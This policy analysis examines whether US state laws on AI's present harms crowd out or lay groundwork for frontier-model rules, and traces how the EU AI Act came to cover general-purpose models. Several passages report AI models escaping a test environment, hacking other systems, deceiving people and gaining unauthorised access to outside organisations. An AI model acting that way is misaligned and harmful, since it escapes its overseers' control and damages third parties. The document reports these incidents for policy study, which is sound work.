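In a smaller study, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026, while participants turned dials to show their reactions. The scripts began with present problems such as jobs, harm to children and privacy, moved on to catastrophe and ended with proposals for regulation. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first version did not make catastrophe seem plausible to conservatives.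 That version relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies.

For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception, in what Engagious calls the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and they found catastrophe much more believable. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are too small to measure an effect. Still, the first round suggests that starting with familiar harms isn't enough to make people take catastrophe seriously, and participants were persuaded instead by an incident that looked like a small version of the catastrophe.

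Participants in the first round supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, incident reports and a way to switch off AI in a crisis. Legislators may therefore be able to pass rules for frontier AI with the support of people who worry mainly about their children or their jobs.

### Concern and priority

Polls from 2026 show widespread concern about both kinds of risk, but the figures for catastrophe depend heavily on the question's wording. In September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In a March YouGov survey, only 41% were concerned that technology of any kind would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 79% about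 its effect on children's development. In May and June, 27% of registered voters told a third pollster that AI was likely to make humanity extinct (The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026)).

Only 6% of voters in that last poll named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so about two in 27 (7%) of those who expected extinction listed it among their top two. Rounding makes the comparison rough, but voters who expected extinction seem hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a priority.

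Legislation depends more on whether voters act on their concern than on how concerned they are. The Quinnipiac poll found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, so frontier rules have public approval, but few voters will punish a legislator for ignoring them. Present harms could crowd out catastrophic risks without changing anyone's opinion of either, if constituents call their legislators only about chatbots.

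Legislators don't simply follow the public's ranking of dangers. In the survey Travis M. describes, relationships with AI companions ranked 15th of 16 concerns, two places below superintelligence, yet California's governor signed the state's companion-chatbot law the same month. The survey question was about emotional dependence in general and did not mention suicide or children, but the contrast suggests that a few identifiable victims can influence legislators more than widespread worry does.

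The experiments are also a poor guide to the effects of years of news coverage. Half of the participants in the same survey read a longer description of each danger, with examples. Their average concern was only 0.14 points higher than the others' on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a few paragraphs barely change what people think, a brief experiment could miss a displacement that builds up over hundreds of stories. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on treating AI as human-like, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

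These studies also do not test the effect of a law. Their participants read about dangers, but crowding out depends on what happens after legislators act on one of them. Single action bias, the tendency to stop after one protective step, would appear only then. A better experiment would tell half the participants that their state had just passed a chatbot law, tell the other half only about the deaths that prompted it, and ask both groups how much they wanted rules for frontier models.

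## What do the AI laws already passed cover?

American states have passed many laws on present harms and very few on catastrophic risk. By one count, 67 of the 144 AI laws that states passed in 2025 restrict deepfakes, and two deal with frontier models. The exact shares depend on which laws the count includes.

### Counts of state laws

State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023 and passed 14 of them, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). MultiState counted 99 AI laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* sorts the 144 into four non-overlapping groups. Sixty-seven laws restrict deepfakes, usually by banning people from making or sharing them or by letting victims sue. Another 28 place duties on private companies that develop or deploy AI. Twenty-two bind only public bodies. One of these, a California law, requires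 police forces to disclose when they used AI to write a report. The remaining 27 impose no duties. Some set up study groups, for instance, and others allow tests of driverless vehicles.

The two frontier laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are among the 28 that bind private companies. Most of the others are much narrower. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) describes the 26 such laws that states had passed by late November, and 15 of them cover only one trade or one use of AI. Of those 15, five concern healthcare, three concern chatbots, two concern sexual deepfakes and two concern pricing algorithms. One of the 15 requires food delivery companies in California to give customers a way to reach a human.

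The 109 AI laws that states had passed in 2026 by 1 July included the fourteen chatbot laws and at least six restricting health insurers' use of AI. Only Illinois's legislators had passed a full frontier law. The July figure covers most of the year's laws, since most legislatures had finished their sessions by then, but it leaves out the California laws that Newsom signed in September. Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counted 159 AI laws in all of 2025. The center publishes its yearly total each December and had not published the 2026 total by the start of that month.

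### Why the totals differ

MultiState defines an AI law very broadly. It tracks bills for clients with varied interests, so its list includes facial recognition laws and budget items that pay for AI teaching. *The State of State AI*, from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counted only bills likely to create duties for private companies, and left out criminal statutes and election laws, among others. It found 210 bills, of which legislatures had passed 20 by October 2025. Deepfake laws are MultiState's largest group, and many of them amend the criminal code, so leaving out criminal statutes removes much of that group.

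| Tracker | AI laws in 2025 | Laws it leaves out | Share of the two frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babwah Brennen | 159 | Data centre laws (37, counted separately) | 1.3% |
| MultiState | 144 | Few | 1.4% |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 20 | Criminal law, elections, governments' own use of AI | 10% |

The gap between 144 and 159 probably comes from smaller decisions of the same kind, such as whether to count a state budget with one clause on AI as an AI law. Even MultiState's own figure varies slightly, with 145 given in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*.

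A narrower selection of states can show the opposite pattern. The law firm Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) follows selected bills in five states that the firm considers leaders on AI. In August 2026 it listed four enacted measures. Three of them, including two from New York, concern the safety of frontier models, and the fourth has a Virginia commission look at independent verification of AI. The tracker's consumer protection list had no enacted laws. The tracker also records that California's governor vetoed SB 11, a bill on digital replicas that the Future of Privacy Forum had listed as passed by the legislature, so the forum's 20 probably includes at least one bill that never became law.

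Trackers also define deepfake laws differently. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, classifies 82 of 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025, or 30%, as deepfake laws. MultiState counted 67 in 2025 alone, which would leave only 15 for the two earlier years, when deepfakes were already a popular subject for legislation. Hayden's count may be lower partly because it puts laws protecting performers' voices and likenesses in a separate group. *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* (2026), from the University of Florida's Public Utility Center, counts only 64 bills on biometrics and deepfakes introduced in 2025, fewer than the 67 deepfake laws that MultiState says passed that year. Calculating the success rate of deepfake bills therefore requires bill and law counts from the same tracker.

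### What federal documents mention

Researchers at MIT and at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recorded which dangers AI laws, bills and policies mention, rather than sorting laws by whom they bind. They took the documents from AGORA, CSET's archive, and their list of 24 risks from an MIT taxonomy.

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which a language model read each document and gave it one of three scores for each risk. The lowest score meant that the document did not mention the risk, the middle one that it did so in a few sentences at most, and the highest that it set out specific measures, usually in a paragraph or more. The researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the model that did best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify more than 950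 documents. The 2026 version (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026) extended this to more than 1,000.

Six documents are a small test, particularly for rare risks, which they may barely mention. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, was still carrying out a fuller validation study in 2026. It also warns that the model tends to count a risk as covered when a document merely contains language about governance. One of the most covered risks in the pilot was "governance failure", the danger that rules and oversight don't keep pace with AI, and this error would especially inflate its apparent coverage. Security weaknesses and lack of transparency also ranked near the top. The least covered risks were the welfare of AI systems, interactions between several AI agents, and the loss of economic and cultural value in human work.

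*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scores to 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The table gives some of the results.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
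| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 17 |
| Interactions between several AI agents | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities that could help cause mass harm, such as developing weapons or deceiving people. More federal documents mention these than mention discrimination, though nearly equal numbers cover each in detail. Of two other categories, one covers fraud and manipulation and the other covers cyberattacks and weapons. One has 160 documents and the other has 112, but it is unclear which is which because the paper's appendix swaps the two definitions.

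Catastrophic risk is much easier to find in these federal documents than in the state counts, for several reasons. State legislators write most criminal law and regulate insurers and the professions, whereas federal officials are responsible for defence, and 415 of the 684 documents mention national security. The federal collection also includes bills that never passed, and it is far easier to name a danger in a bill than to enact a law against it. MultiState puts each law in one group, but a federal document can count towards many risks, and a single sentence about bioweapons is enough for a mention. The taxonomy also has no separate category for deepfakes, which dominate the state counts, so documents about them are spread across several others.

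Hung and colleagues also do not weight the documents by importance, as they acknowledge. A section of a flood-forecasting bill that sets up research fellowships in hydrology, with machine learning as a possible topic, counts as much as a major executive order. Hung and colleagues recommend extending the work to state and local rules, which would show how much of the contrast comes from the level of government and how much from the method.

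### Three laws that are hard to classify

None of the state trackers sorts laws mainly by the kind of danger they address, and they can classify the same law very differently. For example, MultiState lists Texas's HB 149 as a broad law on developers, the Future of Privacy Forum gives it as an example of a regulatory sandbox (a scheme that lets companies test products under lighter rules), and Hayden discusses it under both chatbots and data privacy. Sorting by danger would be more useful for studying crowding out, but some laws would still be hard to classify.

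The number of frontier laws depends on how coders label a law that covers more than one subject, such as Connecticut's law on chatbots and whistleblowers. If they label each law by its main subject, Connecticut's is a chatbot law, and Illinois was the only state to pass a frontier law in the first half of the year. Labeling each clause separately raises the total from one to two, because Connecticut's whistleblower protections then count as frontier legislation.

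New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers to report safety incidents to the state. MultiState classifies it as an AI safety law. Hayden groups it with laws on labelling AI-generated content under transparency, which he treats as a form of consumer protection. Both classifications are defensible because the law uses reporting to address catastrophic risk. A law requiring reports of serious incidents involving any AI system would be even harder to classify, since it would cover both a death linked to a chatbot and a model's escape. Researchers might classify such a law by the scandal that prompted it. But a law prompted by a chatbot death would then count only as a law on present harms, even if it ended up covering catastrophes, which would hide any evidence that regulating present harms lays the groundwork for governing catastrophic risks.

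Two Texas laws on sexual deepfakes pose a different classification problem. SB 441 makes AI apps and websites remove such images within 72 hours of a reasonable request. HB 581 requires apps that generate certain sexual images to use only adults who have consented as source material. MultiState counts SB 441 among the deepfake laws and HB 581 among the laws that bind companies, but each fits both categories, so there are probably slightly more than 67 deepfake laws and slightly more than 28 that place duties on companies. HB 581 addresses a present harm, but a company would have to build its limits into the software, much as it might have to build in a refusal to help with weapons. Classifying the law only by the harm it addresses would miss that similarity.

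One way round these problems is to give each law several scores instead of one label. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores how strongly a proposal relates to each of five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. Connecticut's law could then score on more than one aim. However, a chatbot rule and a bioweapons rule might both score highly on safety and security, so anyone studying crowding out would have to split that aim into present harms and catastrophic risks.

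### Why shares cannot settle the question

A deepfake law mostly protects people in the state that passes it, so every state needs its own. Hayden found such laws in 38 states. But frontier developers sell the same models everywhere, so a law in one large state can change what they do across the country. Engine reports that OpenAI, when it endorsed the Illinois bill, described a kind of "reverse federalism" in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. Two or three frontier laws might therefore have more effect than sixty deepfake laws.

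The small share of frontier laws does not necessarily mean they were crowded out, because the totals also grew. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 86 bills on private-sector AI in 2023 and 589 in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). Frontier laws went from none in 2024 to two in 2025, while laws on present harms also increased and MultiState's total rose by 45.

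The figures for 2026 look more like crowding out. In 2025, legislators proposed chatbot and frontier-model bills at similar rates. The Future of Privacy Forum classed 3.8% of that year's bills under chatbots and 2.9% under frontier models, with another 5.4% under AI safety. In 2026, legislators introduced more than 100 chatbot bills, by Babwah Brennen's count, while only a handful of states considered frontier bills. But the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine could have prompted the chatbot bills without reducing the attention legislators gave to frontier models. If chatbot laws did displace something, it was more likely broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, which Babwah Brennen says almost completely collapsed in 2026. Those laws also address a present harm, and federal pressure may explain their collapse better than the chatbot laws do.

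### A test that could settle it

A proper test would include failed bills as well as laws, because failed bills also show what legislators tried to do. Each bill would get one label for the danger it addresses (present harm, catastrophic risk, both or neither) and another for the legal tool it uses, such as a criminal offence, a right to sue, a safety test or a duty to report. California's AB 316 would count as addressing both dangers, because it stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm by acting on its own, which could matter after a chatbot death or after an escape by a frontier model. The legal tool labels might show whether laws on present harms lay the groundwork for frontier laws, since the drafters of a frontier law can borrow a reporting duty from a chatbot law but have little use for a ban on fake nudes. A language model could do most of the labelling, but people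 would need to check every frontier bill, because there are so few that a handful of mistakes could change the result.

The next step is to compare the change in states that pass a law on present harms with the change over the same period in states that have not passed one. Suppose legislators in the first group introduced two frontier bills a year before their chatbot laws and five afterwards, while those in the second group went from one to three. The second group's increase is an estimate of the effect of factors common to all states, such as more capable models or national news. The estimated effect of the chatbot laws is (5 − 2) − (3 − 1) = 1 extra frontier bill a year, which would be evidence of groundwork. A negative number would be evidence of crowding out.

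This comparison is misleading if the states that pass chatbot laws were already becoming more willing to regulate AI. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, compared states' activity on 385 AI bills. Activity was highest in Democratic-leaning states with younger populations and in richer states with Democratic governors. California and New York, the pioneers of both chatbot and frontier laws, fit both descriptions. Including them would make one kind of law appear to encourage the other even if neither had any effect.

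States where a law on present harms narrowly failed would make a better comparison group. In 2025, for example, Virginia's legislature passed a bill on algorithmic discrimination, but the governor vetoed it. Virginia's legislators had shown interest in the issue and spent time on it, so comparing Virginia with states that enacted such a law would isolate the effects of having the law, such as whether voters and campaigners relax. The comparison would not measure the effect of the legislative time used, because Virginia's legislators had used that time too.

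Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so their legislators could not respond to Raine's death in a regular session in 2026. In 2027, researchers could also compare whether these legislators take up frontier bills more or less readily than legislators who passed chatbot laws in 2026. But four states are a small sample, and their legislators may want to deal with chatbots first.

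Researchers would also need to look inside each legislature. They could check whether members who sponsor a chatbot law later introduce a frontier bill. In California, Senator Padilla sponsored the chatbot law of 2025 and Senator Scott Wiener sponsored SB 53, so neither had to choose between them, but the two bills could still have competed for hearings. Agendas and recordings would show how many minutes committees spent on each kind of bill, and whether work on chatbots added to the total time for AI or took time from other AI bills.

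Only three states have full frontier laws, too few for a statistical test of what leads to them. A study would have to measure earlier steps, such as whether a bill got a hearing and whether amendments weakened it. States also copy one another, so California's chatbot law might affect frontier bills in states without a chatbot law, which would make those states a less reliable comparison group. The American Civil Liberties Union and a research centre at Brown University (ACLU and CNTR, 2026) used computers to analyse 1,804 state and federal bills and the language they borrow from each other. The same technique could show whether frontier bills borrow from laws on present harms or only from earlier frontier bills.

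Nobody appears to have published a study that combines these steps. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, came fairly close. They studied which states adopted AI laws and how legislators voted. They distinguished consumer protection from economic development, but not present harms from catastrophic risk. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, have since assembled what may be the best data for such a study. They searched about 1.45 million state bills, found 3,124 on AI, and used a language model, with human checks, to classify each as regulatory, promotional or procedural. About 62% were regulatory, and a quarter were procedural bills that only set up studies, task forces or reports. To test for crowding out, a researcher would have to label these bills by type of danger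 and link them to the dates of each state's earlier laws.

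## How did the EU's use-based AI law come to cover general-purpose models?

Few laws cover frontier AI, so studying the history of one in detail can reveal more than counting them. The EU AI Act is the most useful case because it began as a law about uses of AI and gained rules for the most capable models while legislators were negotiating it.

### The design of 2021

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The proposal aimed to address the risks of "specific uses of AI" and divided those uses into four levels of risk.

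The European Commission borrowed much of the AI Act's structure from EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as machinery, medical devices and toys. Under that law, a manufacturer must show that its product meets certain requirements before selling it, and national authorities can order dangerous products off the market. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* lists the requirements for high-risk AI: high-quality data, documentation, traceability, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. If an AI system was a safety component of a medical device, the device's existing safety assessment would also cover these requirements.

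Assessing a product's safety requires knowing what it is for, since a toy and a surgical robot need different tests. The proposal therefore relied on each system's "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name.

| Level of risk | Rule proposed in 2021 | Example of a use |
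|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Ban | A public authority scores citizens' trustworthiness |
| High | Requirements and checks before sale | An employer ranks job applicants |
| Limited | People must know they are dealing with AI | A shop runs a customer service chatbot |
| Minimal | No new duties | An office filters out spam |

One large language model can do all four jobs, and its developer may not have intended any of them. Calling the model high-risk because somebody could use it for hiring would make nearly every general model high-risk, including those people only use to draft emails. Treating it as minimal-risk because its developer names no risky use would exempt the most capable systems. Neither choice addresses dangers that come from the model's abilities, such as expert help with a biological weapon, because no provider would declare that as a purpose.

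The Commission expected AI to change. It called its basic choices "future-proof" and proposed a power to add high-risk uses later, but only within eight listed areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. It therefore could not have used that power to cover powerful models in general. According to the memorandum, the law would intervene in "concrete situations where there is a justified cause for concern", or where such concern was foreseeable in the near future. In 2021, biased hiring software fitted that description much better than loss of control did.

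### From exemption to obligation

A bill becomes EU law when the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agree on the same text. The Council dealt with general-purpose AI first and began by exempting it. On 29 November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, circulated a compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2021). It added an article that treated general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, so selling or using one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements.

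The duties would fall on whoever gave the system a purpose. If a company sold another developer's general language model as a tool for ranking job applicants, the company would count as the provider of a high-risk system and would have to meet all the requirements, even if it knew little about how the model worked. The model's developer would only have to cooperate "as appropriate".

If legislators had passed the bill on those terms, the EU would have had a comprehensive AI law that expressly exempted frontier models. Developers could have cited it against any later attempt to regulate those models. The exemption was only in a draft, but it followed naturally from regulating AI by its uses.

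The Council changed course during 2022. Ministers adopted its negotiating position on 6 December, according to europeansources.info's chronology. The Council was still trying to fit general-purpose systems into the existing levels of risk, so a system that people might use for a high-risk purpose would itself have to meet the high-risk requirements. However, these duties would apply only once the Commission had worked out how to adapt them, and a developer could avoid them by ruling out every high-risk use in its instructions.

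National ambassadors approved the first extension to general-purpose AI on 18 November 2022, 12 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT did not prompt it. Ministers adopted the text on 6 December. Researchers and campaigners, including the Future of Life Institute, had pointed out the gap while the bill was still open, and governments had time to respond without a scandal forcing them to.

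ChatGPT had more influence in Parliament. In April 2023, twelve members who worked on AI legislation responded to the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause by promising rules for very powerful AI within the Act. Parliament's position, adopted on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, created a separate category of "foundation models", whose developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers would also have to involve independent experts and register their models. These duties would apply to every foundation model, regardless of its size or use.

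In November, near the end of the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy objected. They proposed in a joint paper that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Two companies building such models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against binding rules. But the governments' stated argument was that the Act, as originally designed, regulated applications of AI and not the technology, and that the risks lay in the applications.

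This is the clearest sign of crowding out in the Act's history, because a design meant for present harms gave three governments a principled reason not to regulate frontier models. They might have found another reason under a different design, since their commercial interests would have been the same.

Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December after three days of talks. Providers of all general-purpose models would have fairly light duties, mainly about documentation, and only providers of the most capable models would have to assess and reduce risks. The deal kept the codes, but as a way for companies to comply with binding law. Parliament formally endorsed the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

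### The rules for general-purpose models

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, covers any AI model that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems. The definition applies however the developer markets the model, but it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

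A smaller group of these models falls under stricter rules for "systemic risk". This means risks that come from a model's most advanced capabilities and significantly affect the EU market, because of either the model's reach or harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The term therefore covers both catastrophic risk and some present harms.

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter this group. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations), a tenth of California's threshold. The second is for the Commission to designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of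 General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the size or quality of the training data, the amount of computation, and how many businesses and people use the model.

Developers can contest the presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that they must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The Commission, unlike California's officials, can also change the threshold. It does so through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

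All providers of general-purpose models have four main duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*:

- They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request.
- They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
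- They must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training.

The first two duties do not apply to models that developers release under a free and open-source licence, unless the models pose systemic risk.

Article 55 of the final text (Council of the European Union, 2024) adds duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, sale or use, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the models and the hardware they run on from attackers.

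These few sentences leave out almost everything an engineer would need to know, such as which tests to run and how much risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice of July 2025 supplies much of that detail. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from companies, academics and campaigners. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies with the law by other means.

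The safety and security chapter differs greatly from the Act's original rules, which regulated uses of AI. Developers must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination isn't among the four, although developers must consider whether a model creates other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. In March 2025, several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that a draft of the Code made the assessment of risks to rights and democracy largely voluntary. The complaint of 2023 applied here, because a text with limited room gave catastrophic risks priority over some present harms. However, the high-risk rules still covered discrimination in hiring and lending separately.

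### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order a company to correct problems and impose fines. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that refusing a request for information is itself punishable.

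These powers took effect shortly after OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to be more active.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to dozens of companies. They covered cybersecurity and safety, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*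 also reports a large number of questions about copyright.

One office must therefore split its attention between copyright and catastrophic risk. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Nobody outside the office knows how it divides its time, so the copyright requests may have delayed safety work or gone to different people.

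On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said of the Act, "It's not just a set of rules on paper anymore." He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this threat new in connection with specific incidents. However, the reported uses of the powers have been requests for information, not fines or recalls.

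By October the AI Office was questioning OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It did so after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such cases. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents these cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

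That doubt goes back to product-safety law, which covers products on the market. The Slovenian text of 2021 had already excluded AI used only for research and development, and the final definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's guide for providers, the duties bind a developer only if it places its model on the EU market. This limit makes sense for toys, which can't hurt children until they are sold, but a frontier model can do damage during testing, before it has any customers.

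Several provisions narrow the gap. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, and developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which may be well before training ends. A company that already sells a systemic-risk model in Europe also has continuing duties for that model. It is harder to say whether the law covers a new model that escapes before the company has decided whether to sell it.

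### What the open bill made possible

Europe might have had to wait longer for rules on frontier models if the Commission had never proposed a law on uses of AI. The AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force, and its duties for general-purpose models applied a year later. If the Commission had instead waited for ChatGPT and proposed a separate law on models in June 2023, at the same pace that law would have entered into force in September 2026. Its duties would have applied from September 2027, about two years later than the actual ones.

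The EU passed its 2026 amendments in about eight months, so the delay might have been shorter, but those amendments changed an existing law that already had definitions and an enforcement office. A separate law could also have failed. By late 2025 the Commission was trying to simplify its AI rules, and France, Germany and Italy would have found it easier to block a law on models alone than to abandon a large package they mostly supported.

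The use-based bill probably led the EU to adopt rules for frontier models earlier than it otherwise would have, which is the groundwork effect. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see the Act's approach to general-purpose AI as a "significant shift from reactive to proactive AI governance". This fits the chronology, since the Council began extending the bill to general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released, and no catastrophe forced the EU to act.

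Luck also played a part, because ChatGPT appeared when the bill had momentum but was not yet finished. If negotiations had moved a year faster, legislators might have enacted something like the 2021 exemption and then faced the slower task of amending a law that companies had already prepared for. The groundwork effect in Europe came from having a bill still open when ChatGPT appeared, and a country that had just passed a law on deepfakes would not gain the same advantage.

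### What it cost

Gstrein and colleagues also raise questions about the Act's enforceability, democratic legitimacy and ability to keep up with technology. The drafting history partly supports the worry about legitimacy. Neither Parliament's position nor the Council's contained a category of systemic-risk models or a threshold of 10^25 operations. Negotiators agreed on both in private in the final weeks, without the impact assessment and public consultation that had preceded the original proposal. They left most of the technical content to a code that experts wrote after the Act passed.

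The threshold shows both the attraction of a simple rule and its weakness. Companies can count training compute, and they know roughly what the count will be before they start, because training a large model takes considerable planning. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, asked what the Chinese developer DeepSeek's efficient models mean for this approach. Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying six operations by the number of parameters in use at a time and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens:

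6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This was about a third of the threshold, although the model competed with some of the best of its time. The presumption would not have applied to it, so the Commission would have had to designate it instead.

Negotiators partly anticipated this weakness. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold as initial and explains that the models in the category may change as the technology advances and society adapts. The powers to designate models and move the threshold make the rule more flexible than most laws, if officials have the staff and political support to use them. The American executive order of October 2023 and later California's SB 53 also relied on compute, so a separate European law would probably have had the same weakness.

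The two sets of rules fit together awkwardly, a problem that a separate law might have avoided. The AI Office supervises general models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk tools. A company that turns a general model into a hiring tool depends on the model developer's documentation to meet its own duties. If the tool discriminates, it may be hard to establish whether the fault lies in the model, the company's changes to it or an employer's use of it. National preparations for enforcement were also well behind schedule. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact for enforcing the Act.

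Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models last, but those rules now apply before much of the original law. The AI Office can already act against the developer of a frontier model, while the duties for hiring and lending systems, which were central to the 2021 proposal, have been postponed.

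## Do rules written for chatbots reach autonomous agents?

The chatbot laws that American states passed in 2025 and 2026 barely reach AI agents. They regulate what a system tells a person, but an agent can do damage without communicating with anyone. Some of the EU's rules reach further because legislators wrote them in more general terms or applied them to the underlying model.

### From messages to actions

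A chatbot produces a reply, and any harm depends on how the reader reacts to it. An agent is usually the same kind of language model connected to ordinary software. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, to send an email or delete a file. The software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then writes the next request. This loop can run for hours without anyone reading the steps.

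*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) illustrates the difference between chatbots and agents with a small vending machine that Anthropic's model Claude ran in the company's offices in 2025. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to suit employees' tastes. But the business had lost money by the end of the month because Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Newer models did much better in the same offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The losses came from a long series of small actions rather than from any single message.

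Control over an agent is also divided. One company trains the model, another builds it into an agent, others supply the email, payment and cloud services, and a customer gives the instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the model's developer has the most technical knowledge but cannot foresee risks that arise only with a particular set of tools. The customer knows the setting but usually knows much less about the model.

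### Three definitions of a companion

New York's law came first and has the narrowest definition. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". The system must do so by remembering earlier sessions to personalise later ones, asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed for providing efficiency improvements", which describes most agents on sale.

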